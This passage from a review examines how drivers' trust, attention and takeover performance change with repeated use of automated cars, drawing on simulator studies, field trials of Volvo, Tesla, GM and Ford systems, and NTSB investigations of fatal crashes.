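Differences in the instructions probably don't explain the early gap. Participants read a short introduction to the system at around the time of their first rating, and the researchers describe the two experiments as identical apart from the limits, which suggests that everyone read the same text. If the autumn version had mentioned that the car would sometimes hand back control, the autumn group might have started with lower trust because they had read about the limits, not because they had experienced them.

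In that case the gap must come from differences between the participants or from chance. The autumn group scored slightly lower on general willingness to trust automation (2.81 against 3.02), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Only 35% of the autumn group had taken part in a simulator study before, compared with 64% of the spring group, and people who know simulators may find a simulated car less alarming. Either way, meeting the limits cannot have caused the gap, because it was there beforehand.

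The group that met limits also looked at the dashboard much more than the other group, and this difference was clearly significant. Nkusi and colleagues interpret it as better monitoring, which seems generous. The researchers counted looks at the dashboard as time off the road, and total time off the road was about the same in both groups, so the people who met limits did not watch the road any more than the others did. They looked more at the display where takeover requests appeared and less at other things inside the car. Some of them may have been waiting for the car to tell them what to do.

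Drivers would also have looked at the messages themselves. Each 25-minute drive included five requests, shown for four seconds each, and five three-second messages when the driver switched the automation back on. Together these displayed extra text for about 35 seconds, or a little over 2% of the drive.

### A silent failure on the last drive

About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, a construction barrier blocked the lane. A sign 50 metres before the barrier set a speed limit of 10 kilometres per hour. The car did not slow down or change lanes, and the dashboard still showed the automation as active. A driver travelling at 30 kilometres per hour had 5.8 seconds between passing the sign and hitting the barrier.

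| | No limits (22 drivers) | Five limits per drive (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 (86%) | 15 (65%) |
| Of those, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 (42%) | 4 (27%) |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

The figures in the top row sound worse than they are. Passing the sign before braking breaks the speed limit, but a car can stop from 30 kilometres per hour in about 12 metres without braking hard, so a driver could wait a second or two to see whether the car would react and still stop comfortably. Coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision is a better sign of danger. Among all drivers, not only those who passed the sign, 36% of the group without limits and 17% of the group with limits came that close.

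With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The reaction times are stronger evidence. A randomly chosen driver who had met limits would react faster than a randomly chosen driver from the other group about 67% of the time. The confidence interval runs from 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 84%.

In the study by Nkusi and colleagues, drivers who had received at least twenty warnings reacted faster than the other drivers when the car failed without warning. The researchers had considered that drivers who are warned every time the car needs help might come to expect a warning and react more slowly without one, but they found no sign of this.

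It is less clear why they were quicker. The researchers link it to how limits had shaped trust and monitoring, but practice is at least as good an explanation. Drivers in this group had taken over at least twenty times at four seconds' notice, while many in the other group may never have needed to take over. The quicker drivers had also had to steer around a postal van themselves, so they already associated an obstruction in the lane with trouble. And they had trusted the car less from the beginning, which might have made them readier to step in with or without the limits. Practice and learned cues would be benefits of announcing limits, but the lower starting trust would not, because the limits did not produce it.

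The experiment also cannot show that repeated use made anyone slower. Every driver met the barrier on the fifth drive, so there are no data on how people new to the car would have reacted. Nkusi and colleagues attribute the near-collisions to drivers' adaptation, but some people would probably have reacted late on the first day too. A third group that met the barrier on its first drive would have shown whether repeated use slowed reactions.

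Comparison with Mishler's experiment suggests that the amount of use did not by itself determine whether drivers avoided the obstacle. After three short drives, most of his students failed to avoid roadworks about six seconds away when they got no warning. The Munich drivers had a similar amount of time to react but nearly two hours' experience, and 42 of 45 avoided the barrier. They also sat in a full-size car, were told before each drive that they had to monitor the system, and received warnings when they looked away for too long. Any of these differences could have mattered more than the extra experience.

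### A week of commuting at Level 3

At Level 3, a fall in monitoring over several days is a problem only if the driver can no longer take over when prompted.

Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019), in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, had 49 people make a half-hour commute on each of five consecutive days. The car drove itself for about 20 minutes in the middle of each trip. Participants brought whatever they would want on such a journey, and some rearranged the cabin to suit. More than 80% used a phone, up to a quarter read something on paper, and a few fell asleep. On Monday, they looked at the road for about a third of the automated stretch. By Friday, this had fallen significantly, to less than 20%.

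Trust was already high on the first day, at 5.4 out of 7, and generally increased during the week. Large and colleagues write that it was significantly higher at the end of the week than at the start, but the pairwise differences they report are between Tuesday and the last three days. They report none between Monday and any later day, so the evidence for growth over the whole week is weaker than their wording implies.

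On a normal day, drivers received a "prepare to drive" message a minute before the handover and another message ten seconds before it. On Thursday, bad weather forced an emergency handover with an urgent alarm and only the ten-second message. Trust did not fall on that day or the next. By then the drivers had been through three routine handovers, and the weather was an obvious reason for the short warning. But they rated their trust only at the end of the journey, several minutes after the handover, and single-session experiments have shown that trust can dip and recover in that time.

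Drivers became better at taking over during the week, even though they watched the road less. In the first seconds after they took control on Monday, the car drifted an average of more than two metres to the left, and after ten seconds it was still out of its lane. On Tuesday and Wednesday, drivers needed about eight seconds to get back within the lane. On Thursday and Friday, they stayed in it. Steering was steadiest after the emergency handover, and Large and colleagues attributed this to the alarm having woken people up.

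So a driver can pay less attention to the road from day to day and still resume control more smoothly, at least with ten seconds' notice. Some of the improvement probably came from getting used to the simulator, which had a video-game steering wheel. Ten seconds is also a short window for judging recovery, since Schwarz, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, found that drivers took 15 to 25 seconds after physically taking over to drive normally again.

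### Longer drives and higher automation

In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020) ran six sessions with 30 drivers. Two of the sessions were two-hour drives, which gave people time to get bored. The Level 3 car issued takeover requests 15 seconds ahead of situations such as motorway exits, roadworks and poor lane markings.

Between the first session and the sixth, drivers' average agreement rose from 1.72 to 2.00 for a statement about trusting the system, and from 2.07 to 2.50 for one about using the time for other activities. Their agreement that they monitored their surroundings more fell further, from 0.80 to 0.07. The reported significance tests compare each average with a fixed score of 1, not the first session with the last, so they do not show that the changes were more than chance. The drivers' behaviour was consistent with these ratings.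 With repeated use, they spent more time on other activities, especially those that needed both hands, and paid less attention to the road.

The trust ratings also moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling from 0.88 to 0.59. One would expect this, because the system had worked as promised for everyone.

Wörle and Metz, in *Misuse or abuse of automation*, report that half the participants in a simulator study of adaptation to a Level 3 system slept during the study, which Level 3 does not allow, and that sleep impaired their takeovers. A driver who has just woken up needs longer to understand what is happening than one who was reading a book. Drivers would probably sleep much less in a study with a single short drive.

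The instructions in these studies affect how participants can show reliance. Nkusi and colleagues told participants to keep the automation on unless they felt uncomfortable or unsafe, so those with mild doubts could do little about them except look up. Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) let drivers switch the system on and off freely in six sessions with 61 drivers. Drivers' decisions to use the system were therefore also a measure of reliance, and this free choice is closer to how owners use their cars.

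At Level 4, the car can bring itself to safety without help from the driver. In *Calibration of Trust in Automated Driving*, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022) gave 61 people two sessions with a highly automated car that drove either smoothly or abruptly. They compared those who already trusted automated driving with those who didn't. Trust rose in both groups with both driving styles, though it also went up and down with particular events on the road.

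The increase among the trustful drivers is stronger evidence that trust grew. As in the Korean study, part of the increase among the distrustful drivers could come from unusually low first ratings. The same effect should have lowered the trustful drivers' ratings, but they rose too.

Manchon and colleagues found that initial trust made no difference to how well people responded to an unplanned takeover request. This makes the autumn group's lower starting trust a less likely reason for their quicker reactions in the Munich experiment. But trust may matter more in a silent failure, which drivers have to notice without a request.

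Drivers also get used to a car in different ways, which averages hide. Schwarz and colleagues used comfort as a rough stand-in for trust, asking 20 drivers to rate it 18 times during a practice drive and two half-hour drives in a single visit. Some drivers were about as comfortable at the start as at the end. Others began uneasy and then levelled off, and a third group was still growing more comfortable when the session ended. Averaging all 20 would give a gentle rise that describes few of them. A single session is most misleading for the third group, because it doesn't show where their trust would have settled.

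### Trust after four months

Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, measured trust before, during and after simulated drives with takeover requests, and again four months later. Trust rose during the drives. At the four-month follow-up it had dropped, but it was still higher than before the experiment.

The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale in Munich, where people gained some trust during a drive and lost part of it before the next. Before trying an automated car, people base their trust mostly on hearsay and their general attitude to machines. A short experience with a car that works seems to change their trust for months.

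Forgetting is the most obvious explanation for the drop, but people may also have come to trust automation less because they read about a crash or tried a friend's car during the four months. If only some participants returned, they may have been the ones who liked the system, which would make the lasting gain look larger than it was.

What people forget affects their safety. A driver who has lost some confidence in the car will probably watch it more closely at first, but one who remembers that the car was good and forgets that it needed help at left turns is in more danger than before. Researchers cannot distinguish between these drivers by trust ratings alone, so they would also have to ask returning participants what the car could and couldn't do.

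Qu and colleagues found that participants' initial trust and general tendency to trust had a stable influence on their later trust. This is another reason to be careful when comparing groups that differ before the first drive.

### Warnings in one stage or two

Qu and colleagues also compared two ways of handing control to the driver. The one-stage warning was only a takeover request, while the two-stage warning asked drivers to monitor the road before requesting a takeover. Drivers trusted the system more with the two-stage warning.

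An early takeover request gives people time to stop what they are doing and see the problem for themselves, so it surprises them less. Nkusi and colleagues similarly suspect that their requests kept trust down in the group that received them because they were frequent and urgent, giving drivers only four seconds. They point out that an earlier study with a single request and ten seconds' notice found no effect on trust. The gap in trust between the groups before the first drive weakens this argument, but a request that leaves four seconds is bound to feel more like a failure than one that leaves fifteen.

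The routine handovers in the week-long commuting study also had two stages, and leaving out the early stage on Thursday did not lower trust. Drivers may come to like an early warning without blaming the car when bad weather prevents one.

A warning that raises trust is not necessarily better. At Level 2, a driver who relies on an early prompt may stop watching the road until it comes, but the car can fail without giving one.

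Large and colleagues measured what drivers did as well as what they felt. Some drivers had a display that showed the condition of the car's sensors in green, amber or red. In Thursday's emergency, these drivers looked at the road and had a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than drivers without the display. Another group was advised to check for hazards before taking control. Only 36% of this group checked both side mirrors, but that was more than among drivers who were simply told to resume control, of whom 4% checked the left mirror and none checked the right. The advice did not necessarily make driving steadier afterwards.

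### How long is "long-term"?

"Long-term" can refer to how many hours people use a system, how many days their sessions span, or how much time has passed since the last session. In the study by Qu and colleagues, the last measurement came after four months, but participants did not necessarily use an automated car throughout that time.

In 2025, the Technical University of Munich announced a review by Nkusi, Grabbe and Bengler, *Long-term is no term*, and mentioned misleading uses of "long-term" in research on drivers and their vehicles. "Longitudinal" is used just as loosely. *A longitudinal simulator study to explore drivers' behaviour during highly-automated driving* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2017) followed six people who made five half-hour journeys in one working week.

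Citing earlier reviews, Nkusi and colleagues say that experiments with several sessions per person are scarce, especially for partial automation. One reason is that when people return for repeat sessions, the same number of sessions covers fewer participants, and some may drop out. The first Munich experiment lost three of its 30 recruits to missed appointments and five more to technical problems. *Systemizing Long-Term Research* adds that researchers struggle to define how long a study must last to capture a change in behaviour.

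Metz and colleagues list phases of adaptation that give a rough idea of how long it takes. The first encounter lasts the first day, or one to six hours. Learning takes three to four weeks, and a phase called "trust" covers the first one to six months. Adjustment and readjustment continue for up to two years. The table compares the repeated-drive studies with this timescale.

| Study | Sessions | Driving with automation, per person |
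|---|---|---|
| Nkusi and colleagues | 5, over 9 to 13 days | About 2 hours |
| Large and colleagues (2019) | 5, over 5 days | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Metz and colleagues (2020) | 6 | Up to about 6 hours |

The drivers in these three studies used automation for so few hours that none had clearly got beyond a first encounter with it. Someone who spends 40 minutes a day in an automated car would accumulate more hours than participants in the longest study within two working weeks.

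More hours may not be enough. Nkusi and colleagues conclude from the 2025 review that adaptation depends more on which events people experience, and in what order, than on how long they use a system. Their own two groups spent the same time in the car but experienced different events, although the groups' uneven start makes it hard to say how much the events contributed. The failure came last for everyone, so the experiment does not show how people drive in the days after a failure, or whether they go back to looking away.

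## Studies of drivers on real roads

Researchers study how drivers use automation in traffic by lending people a car equipped with cameras for days or weeks, or by collecting data from cars people already own. These drivers face real danger, and most decide for themselves when to switch the automation on. Their behaviour is therefore more natural, but its causes are harder to identify.

### Ten drives with adaptive cruise control

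Adaptive cruise control keeps the car at a set speed and a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had 15 drivers make ten drives with such a system. Acceptance levelled off at the second drive and trust at the fifth, according to a summary by Nkusi and colleagues, and both followed the power law of learning.

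Under this law, practice makes the most difference at the start, and each doubling of practice closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. For trust, one way to write it is:

trust on drive n = final trust − first gap × n^(−b)

The first gap is the difference between final trust and trust on the first drive, and b determines how fast the gap closes. In an invented example, trust starts at 4 on a 7-point scale and would eventually reach 6, and b is 1. Trust is then 5 on the second drive, 5.6 on the fifth and 5.8 on the tenth. Drives two to five add 1.6 points in total, and drives six to ten add only 0.2.

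On such a curve, trust keeps growing but appears to level off once the gains are too small to detect. A gain of 0.2 points would be hard to detect with 15 drivers.

Trust may level off because drivers have stopped encountering anything new, so stable trust is not necessarily well calibrated. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis that includes this road study, also reports a simulator experiment in which forgetting system limits they had not encountered made drivers less aware of the situation around them as early as the second drive.

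### Four weeks with a partially automated car

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90 cars to people in the Boston area for four weeks each. Volvo designed the car's partial automation system, Pilot Assist, for drivers who keep at least one hand on the wheel most of the time.

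In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied ten of these drivers. As the weeks passed, the drivers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed the data from these ten drivers (group A) and added 19 more drivers. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers put people who drove between the updates in group B and people who drove after both in group C. The first update made the automated steering cut out less often, and the second made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent.

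Analysts coded video of 139 hours of motorway driving. They counted phone use, use of the car's controls, eating, grooming and handling objects as distractions. The table shows the percentage of driving time spent on these activities and with both hands off the wheel.

| Group and driving mode | Distracted, weeks 1–2 | Distracted, weeks 3–4 | Hands off, weeks 1–2 | Hands off, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
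| A, Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| A, manual | 12.1% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| B, Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| B, manual | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| C, Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| C, manual | 15.2% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Reagan and colleagues report these changes as odds ratios. In group B, for example, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose roughly fourfold, from about 7 to 93 in the first fortnight to 25 to 75 in the second. In their statistical model, which allows for repeated observations of the same driver, the odds ratio was 4.4.

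In group A, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose 3.3-fold, just short of statistical significance, and the odds of having both hands off the wheel rose significantly, by a factor of 9.6. Group B became more distracted but almost never let go of the wheel. Group C did not change significantly on either measure, but its drivers were already distracted almost a third of the time in the first two weeks.

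Comparing Pilot Assist with manual driving gave similar results. In the first fortnight, the odds of distraction were 2.3 times as high with Pilot Assist in group C, while groups A and B showed no significant difference. In the second fortnight, the difference was significant only in group B, where the odds were 3.3 times as high with Pilot Assist. The odds of having both hands off the wheel were higher with Pilot Assist throughout. The odds ratio rose from 3.8 to 17 in group A and fell from 11 to 8 in group C.

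The figure of 17 also appears in a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which announced the first results. After finding errors in the video coding, IIHS wrote that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. In the later paper, 17 is the ratio between Pilot Assist and manual driving, so the correction probably describes the wrong comparison.

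The results for groups A and B also depend on very little driving. In the analysed video from the second fortnight, group A's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined total of one hour, so they had both hands off the wheel for less than four minutes of driving. Group B's rise in distraction comes from about nine minutes of activity, and one driver eating a long meal could account for much of it.

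Group C used the system far more, averaging two hours per driver in the first fortnight, while drivers in groups A and B averaged less than 20 minutes over the whole month. If people adapt within their first hour or so of use, group C may have changed as much as the others did, but so early that comparing fortnights would not show it.

Group C differed in other ways too. The researchers had recruited its members by how far they drove, and their training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas earlier participants had heard more about its limits. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have led group C to become distracted sooner. The study cannot separate these explanations.

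The researchers connect the changes to growing trust, but they surveyed attitudes to technology only at the start and end of the month. Drivers may have looked for something else to do because supervising was boring, even if they trusted the car no more than before.

### A month with Tesla's Autopilot

For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent 2020 Tesla Model 3 cars to 14 people who had never used partial automation. The car's Autopilot system used the turning force on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was holding it. If it detected too little force, it showed a visual reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

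With Autopilot, silent reminders that did not escalate rose from 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the warnings became unpleasant. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

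The evidence that drivers watched the road less is weaker. Around the silent reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking at places such as their lap rose by 9 percentage points, but the share spent looking at the car's central display fell by 8, so the share left for the road can have changed only slightly. Mueller and colleagues also analysed only the seconds around reminders, so their data do not show how attentive drivers were during the rest of the trip.

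### Where drivers look

A driver can hold the wheel without watching the road, so some studies measure where drivers look. In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019), ten people drove a Tesla Model S on a busy interstate during a week of commuting. They spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, and so was the longest total time looking away during a cluster of glances. The study compared driving with and without automation, so it does not show whether glances grew longer over the week.

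At Level 3, drivers are allowed to look away from the road. In *Repeated conditionally automated driving on the road* (2023), Dillmann and colleagues gave 21 people a 50-minute ride on a German commuter motorway on each of three consecutive days. The study used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly drives a car that appears to drive itself.

Participants took about 5.6 seconds to respond to routine takeover requests, and became 0.72 seconds faster over the three rides. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers 20 metres in 0.72 seconds. Participants responded to an urgent request at the end of the third ride in 5.28 seconds, which was not detectably different from their routine response times on that ride.

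Within each ride, people spent more and more time looking away, and their longest glance away got longer. But neither measure changed from one ride to the next, so people seem to have started each day more attentive than they had ended the last. Similarly, trust in the Munich simulator tended to rise during a drive and fall back before the next.

In both road and simulator studies, drivers get better at responding to takeover requests with practice. Results differ on whether they look away more from one drive to the next. In the week-long commuting simulator study, drivers watched the road less by Friday than on Monday, but drivers on a real motorway showed no such change over three days. At Level 2, distraction rose in two of the Volvo groups, while drivers in the Munich simulator continued to look away about 20% of the time. The monitoring systems may explain part of this difference, because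 the Munich simulator warned drivers who looked away for too long, whereas the Volvo checked only their hands.

### Newer systems that monitor gaze

Carmakers have since moved towards cameras that track where the driver is looking. Tesla, for instance, now uses an interior camera to check whether the driver is watching the road, TechSpot reported in 2026. The kind of monitoring in the Volvo and Tesla studies is therefore going out of use.

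General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads while a camera monitors their face. LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues collected ten months of data from 5,829 owners' cars from the 2021 model year for *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*. Drivers received at least one reminder to pay attention in 49% of the periods when they used the system. In 90% of cases, they responded before the car asked them to take over. Reminders were common, but these totals don't measure whether they became more or less frequent as owners gained experience.

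In *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI*, Llaneras, Glaser and colleagues (2025) studied 27 drivers who covered 354,768 miles over 14 months with a partially automated system that monitored their attention. The drivers responded quickly to reminders and takeover alerts, and the researchers found no evidence that drivers grew used to the alerts and began to ignore them.

The finding by Llaneras and colleagues is encouraging, but it does not show whether drivers looked away more as the months passed, because drivers can respond quickly to every reminder and still need reminders more often. In the Tesla study, drivers put a hand back on the wheel about as quickly in the fourth week as in the first, although reminders had become more frequent.

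Regular users of gaze-monitored systems still report doing other things while driving. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 users each of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving with the system on than without it. Super Cruise and Autopilot users were especially likely to report activities that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road.

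The older difference between automated and manual driving seems to persist with gaze monitoring, at least in what drivers report. It is unknown whether these drivers also become more distracted from week to week, as two of the Volvo groups did.

### Drivers choose when to switch the system on

In the Super Cruise study, the odds that owners had the system on were 2.1 times as high in free-flowing traffic as in traffic that flowed freely only half the time. The odds were twice as high outside cities as in fully urban areas, and 1.7 times as high in dry weather as in moderate rain.

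Drivers' choices about where to use automation can make it look safer than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that drivers brake hard once per 100 miles on clear roads and four times per 100 miles in heavy traffic, with or without automation. If they do 90% of their automated driving and half of their manual driving on clear roads, with the rest in heavy traffic, they will brake hard 1.3 times per 100 miles with automation and 2.5 times without it. Automation will seem to cut hard braking by almost half, although it has no effect.

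LeBlanc and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing the same vehicles on the same stretches of road at similar times. Hard braking was still 37% less frequent with Super Cruise at typical traffic levels. But matching cannot remove every difference, because a driver may switch the system off after seeing brake lights ahead. The researchers also suspect that owners chose to use Super Cruise in lighter traffic, since median speeds in congested conditions were slightly higher with it on.

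The same caution applies to Tesla's *Article 39*, which collects evidence on the supervised self-driving system it sells. It reports 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking activations with the system in use than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. If a driver takes over as a situation becomes dangerous and the car then brakes, the analysis may count the braking as manual driving unless it corrects for the handover.

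Selection can also distort studies of attention. Drivers tend to switch the automation on when the road is empty, and they may look away more on an empty road whether or not it is on. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* compared times when 19 drivers had their systems on with times when the systems were available but off. Drivers looked away more and were more likely to browse on their phones with the systems on. However, a system can be available in light or heavy traffic, so this comparison only partly solves the problem.

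A larger study, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, found no such link. Its 120 participants borrowed partially automated cars for four weeks and drove 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both steering and speed control active. They did things unrelated to driving, but this did not depend on whether they were using the automation. The two studies differ in their drivers, cars and comparisons, so it is unclear why their results conflict.

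Over a month, drivers can also change where they use automation. Someone might try a borrowed car's system on every kind of road in the first week and only on quiet motorways by the fourth. Their average distraction with the system on would then rise, even if they behaved the same as before on each kind of road. The rise would be a sign of better calibration, because they had learned where the system works well. In the Volvo study, drivers also used automation less in the second fortnight, so those who disliked it may have contributed less to the later averages.

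### Measuring trust and failures outside the simulator

Researchers would need to ask drivers about trust as well as record their behaviour to tell growing trust from boredom or a better choice of roads. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) did both in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*. Thirty people used partially automated cars on their commutes for six to eight weeks. The researchers surveyed their trust, recorded video, and ran on-road tests of attention and brain activity before and after this period.

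Related work by McDonnell, another member of this team, suggests that the type of road matters. According to Reagan and colleagues' summary, after six weeks of practice drivers had a lower mental workload with automation than on their first drive, but only on the simpler of two interstates. However, their workload after practice was higher with automation than in manual driving, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone relaxes as they get used to the system.

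Failures are harder to study because researchers cannot make a car swerve in traffic. Warnings that the system has reached a limit are common. The Super Cruise cars issued 248,883 takeover requests in 2.8 million miles, about one every 11 miles. But a silent failure produces no warning for the car to record, and researchers cannot arrange for every driver to encounter the same failure after the same amount of use.

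Researchers have more control at a test site than on public roads. In *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023), passengers at a Jaguar Land Rover test facility rode alone in a driverless pod at up to 10 kilometres per hour. On one of nine rides, the pod headed for what looked like a solid wall, stopped about 15 centimetres away and lost power. This happened on the fifth ride for 25 people and on the first ride for another 25.

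Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups. After the late failure it recovered at once, and within two rides it was higher than before. After the early failure it took about seven rides to return to its starting level, but by the ninth ride both groups reported the same level of trust. Proctor suggests that people who had already had four good rides saw the failure as a glitch.

Ebinger and colleagues also found similar losses of trust after early and late failures, but none of their drivers were new to the car when the failures occurred. The pod study suggests that a failure on the first ride slows the recovery of trust more than it deepens the initial loss. However, Proctor ran the two groups as separate studies and reports no statistical tests. The passengers had an emergency stop button but no road to supervise, so their ratings do not show how closely a driver would watch the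 road after a similar fright.

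## Crash investigations

Crash investigators can reconstruct dangerous failures that researchers cannot stage on public roads. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes, determines their probable causes and recommends changes. It does not regulate carmakers or assign blame. For crashes involving automation, it combines data from the car with phone records, interviews and its own tests.

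### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental system that did all the driving on mapped routes. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency. The table gives the sequence of events from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

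| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| After 5.6 | Also classifies her as an unknown object and as a cyclist | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
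| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 mph | |

The car first detected the woman from roughly 100 metres away. It tracked her until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The two failures are probably connected, because a pedestrian crossing a road moves differently from a cyclist riding along it or a parked vehicle.

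Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to rely on the operator instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

In Tempe, unlike in most of the recognition experiments, nobody was checking the computer's answers, because the only person who could have overruled the car was looking away. The system changed its answer at least twice in a few seconds. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This suggests that Uber had fixed this error, but it is not evidence that the software would recognise other unfamiliar objects.

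The operator was on her second lap of an established 11.2-mile test route, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience and poor knowledge of the system as factors. Video showed her looking away for long periods throughout the trip, and phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. Her inattention in the last six seconds was part of a longer pattern. As in Lee and See's feedback loop, looking away may have kept her from seeing errors that would have made her more careful.

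The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which means poor monitoring of automation that usually works.

The NTSB also criticised Uber for failing to recognise and control this risk. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. This gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching the road. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

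### A known steering error in Mountain View

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot veered left on a motorway in Mountain View, California, into the area between the main lanes and a carpool exit. The driver was playing a game on his phone. The car hit a concrete barrier at over 70 mph, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper, and the driver died. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a discussion of the NTSB's findings, adds that the cushioning device in front of the barrier was already damaged and no longer worked.

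The driver had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before, according to records that the NTSB released in 2020. He was still relying on the system there despite knowing about the error.

One possible reason is that the car kept working everywhere else. Someone who regularly drives the same road can see far more successes between steering errors than the three or so that made up for an error in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

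He had also not crashed during the earlier errors. Yang's participants lost less trust after an algorithm's error if their own final answer was right. Similarly, a driver who has corrected a steering error may remember it as something he can handle. He may then rely on his own ability to step in as much as on the car, but he can step in only if he is watching.

Alternatively, the driver may not have trusted the car at that spot at all. To act on what he knew, he had to remember it at the right moment, and at 70 mph a car travels more than 30 metres every second. Someone absorbed in a game can easily pass the point where he had meant to look up. Lee and See describe a driver in fog who also fails to act on what he knows.

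The car's method of monitoring the driver made such lapses easier. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB concludes that drivers can disengage for long periods and that checking their interaction with the steering wheel is an inadequate safeguard. Before an earlier fatal crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time.

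### BlueCruise in San Antonio and Philadelphia

Ford's BlueCruise is a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways while a camera checks their gaze. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, eight days apart. Both crashes happened at night, and they killed three people in total. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away in either crash, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

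The driver in San Antonio, Texas, had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He was following directions to a charging station when he hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The camera system recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
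| Road | 0.2 |

The driver watched the road for only one second out of five, but the system classified him as attentive throughout. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds could restart the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, watching the road only 4% of the time.

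The system had warned the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB combined these warnings with the gaze record and calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead had seen it and changed lanes. The Ford driver's glances were probably too short for him to do the same. Drivers on a quiet motorway at night also have little reason to expect a stopped car, and people often miss hazards they rarely see. The NTSB cites a 2022 experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which participants watched brief clips of road scenes. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard.

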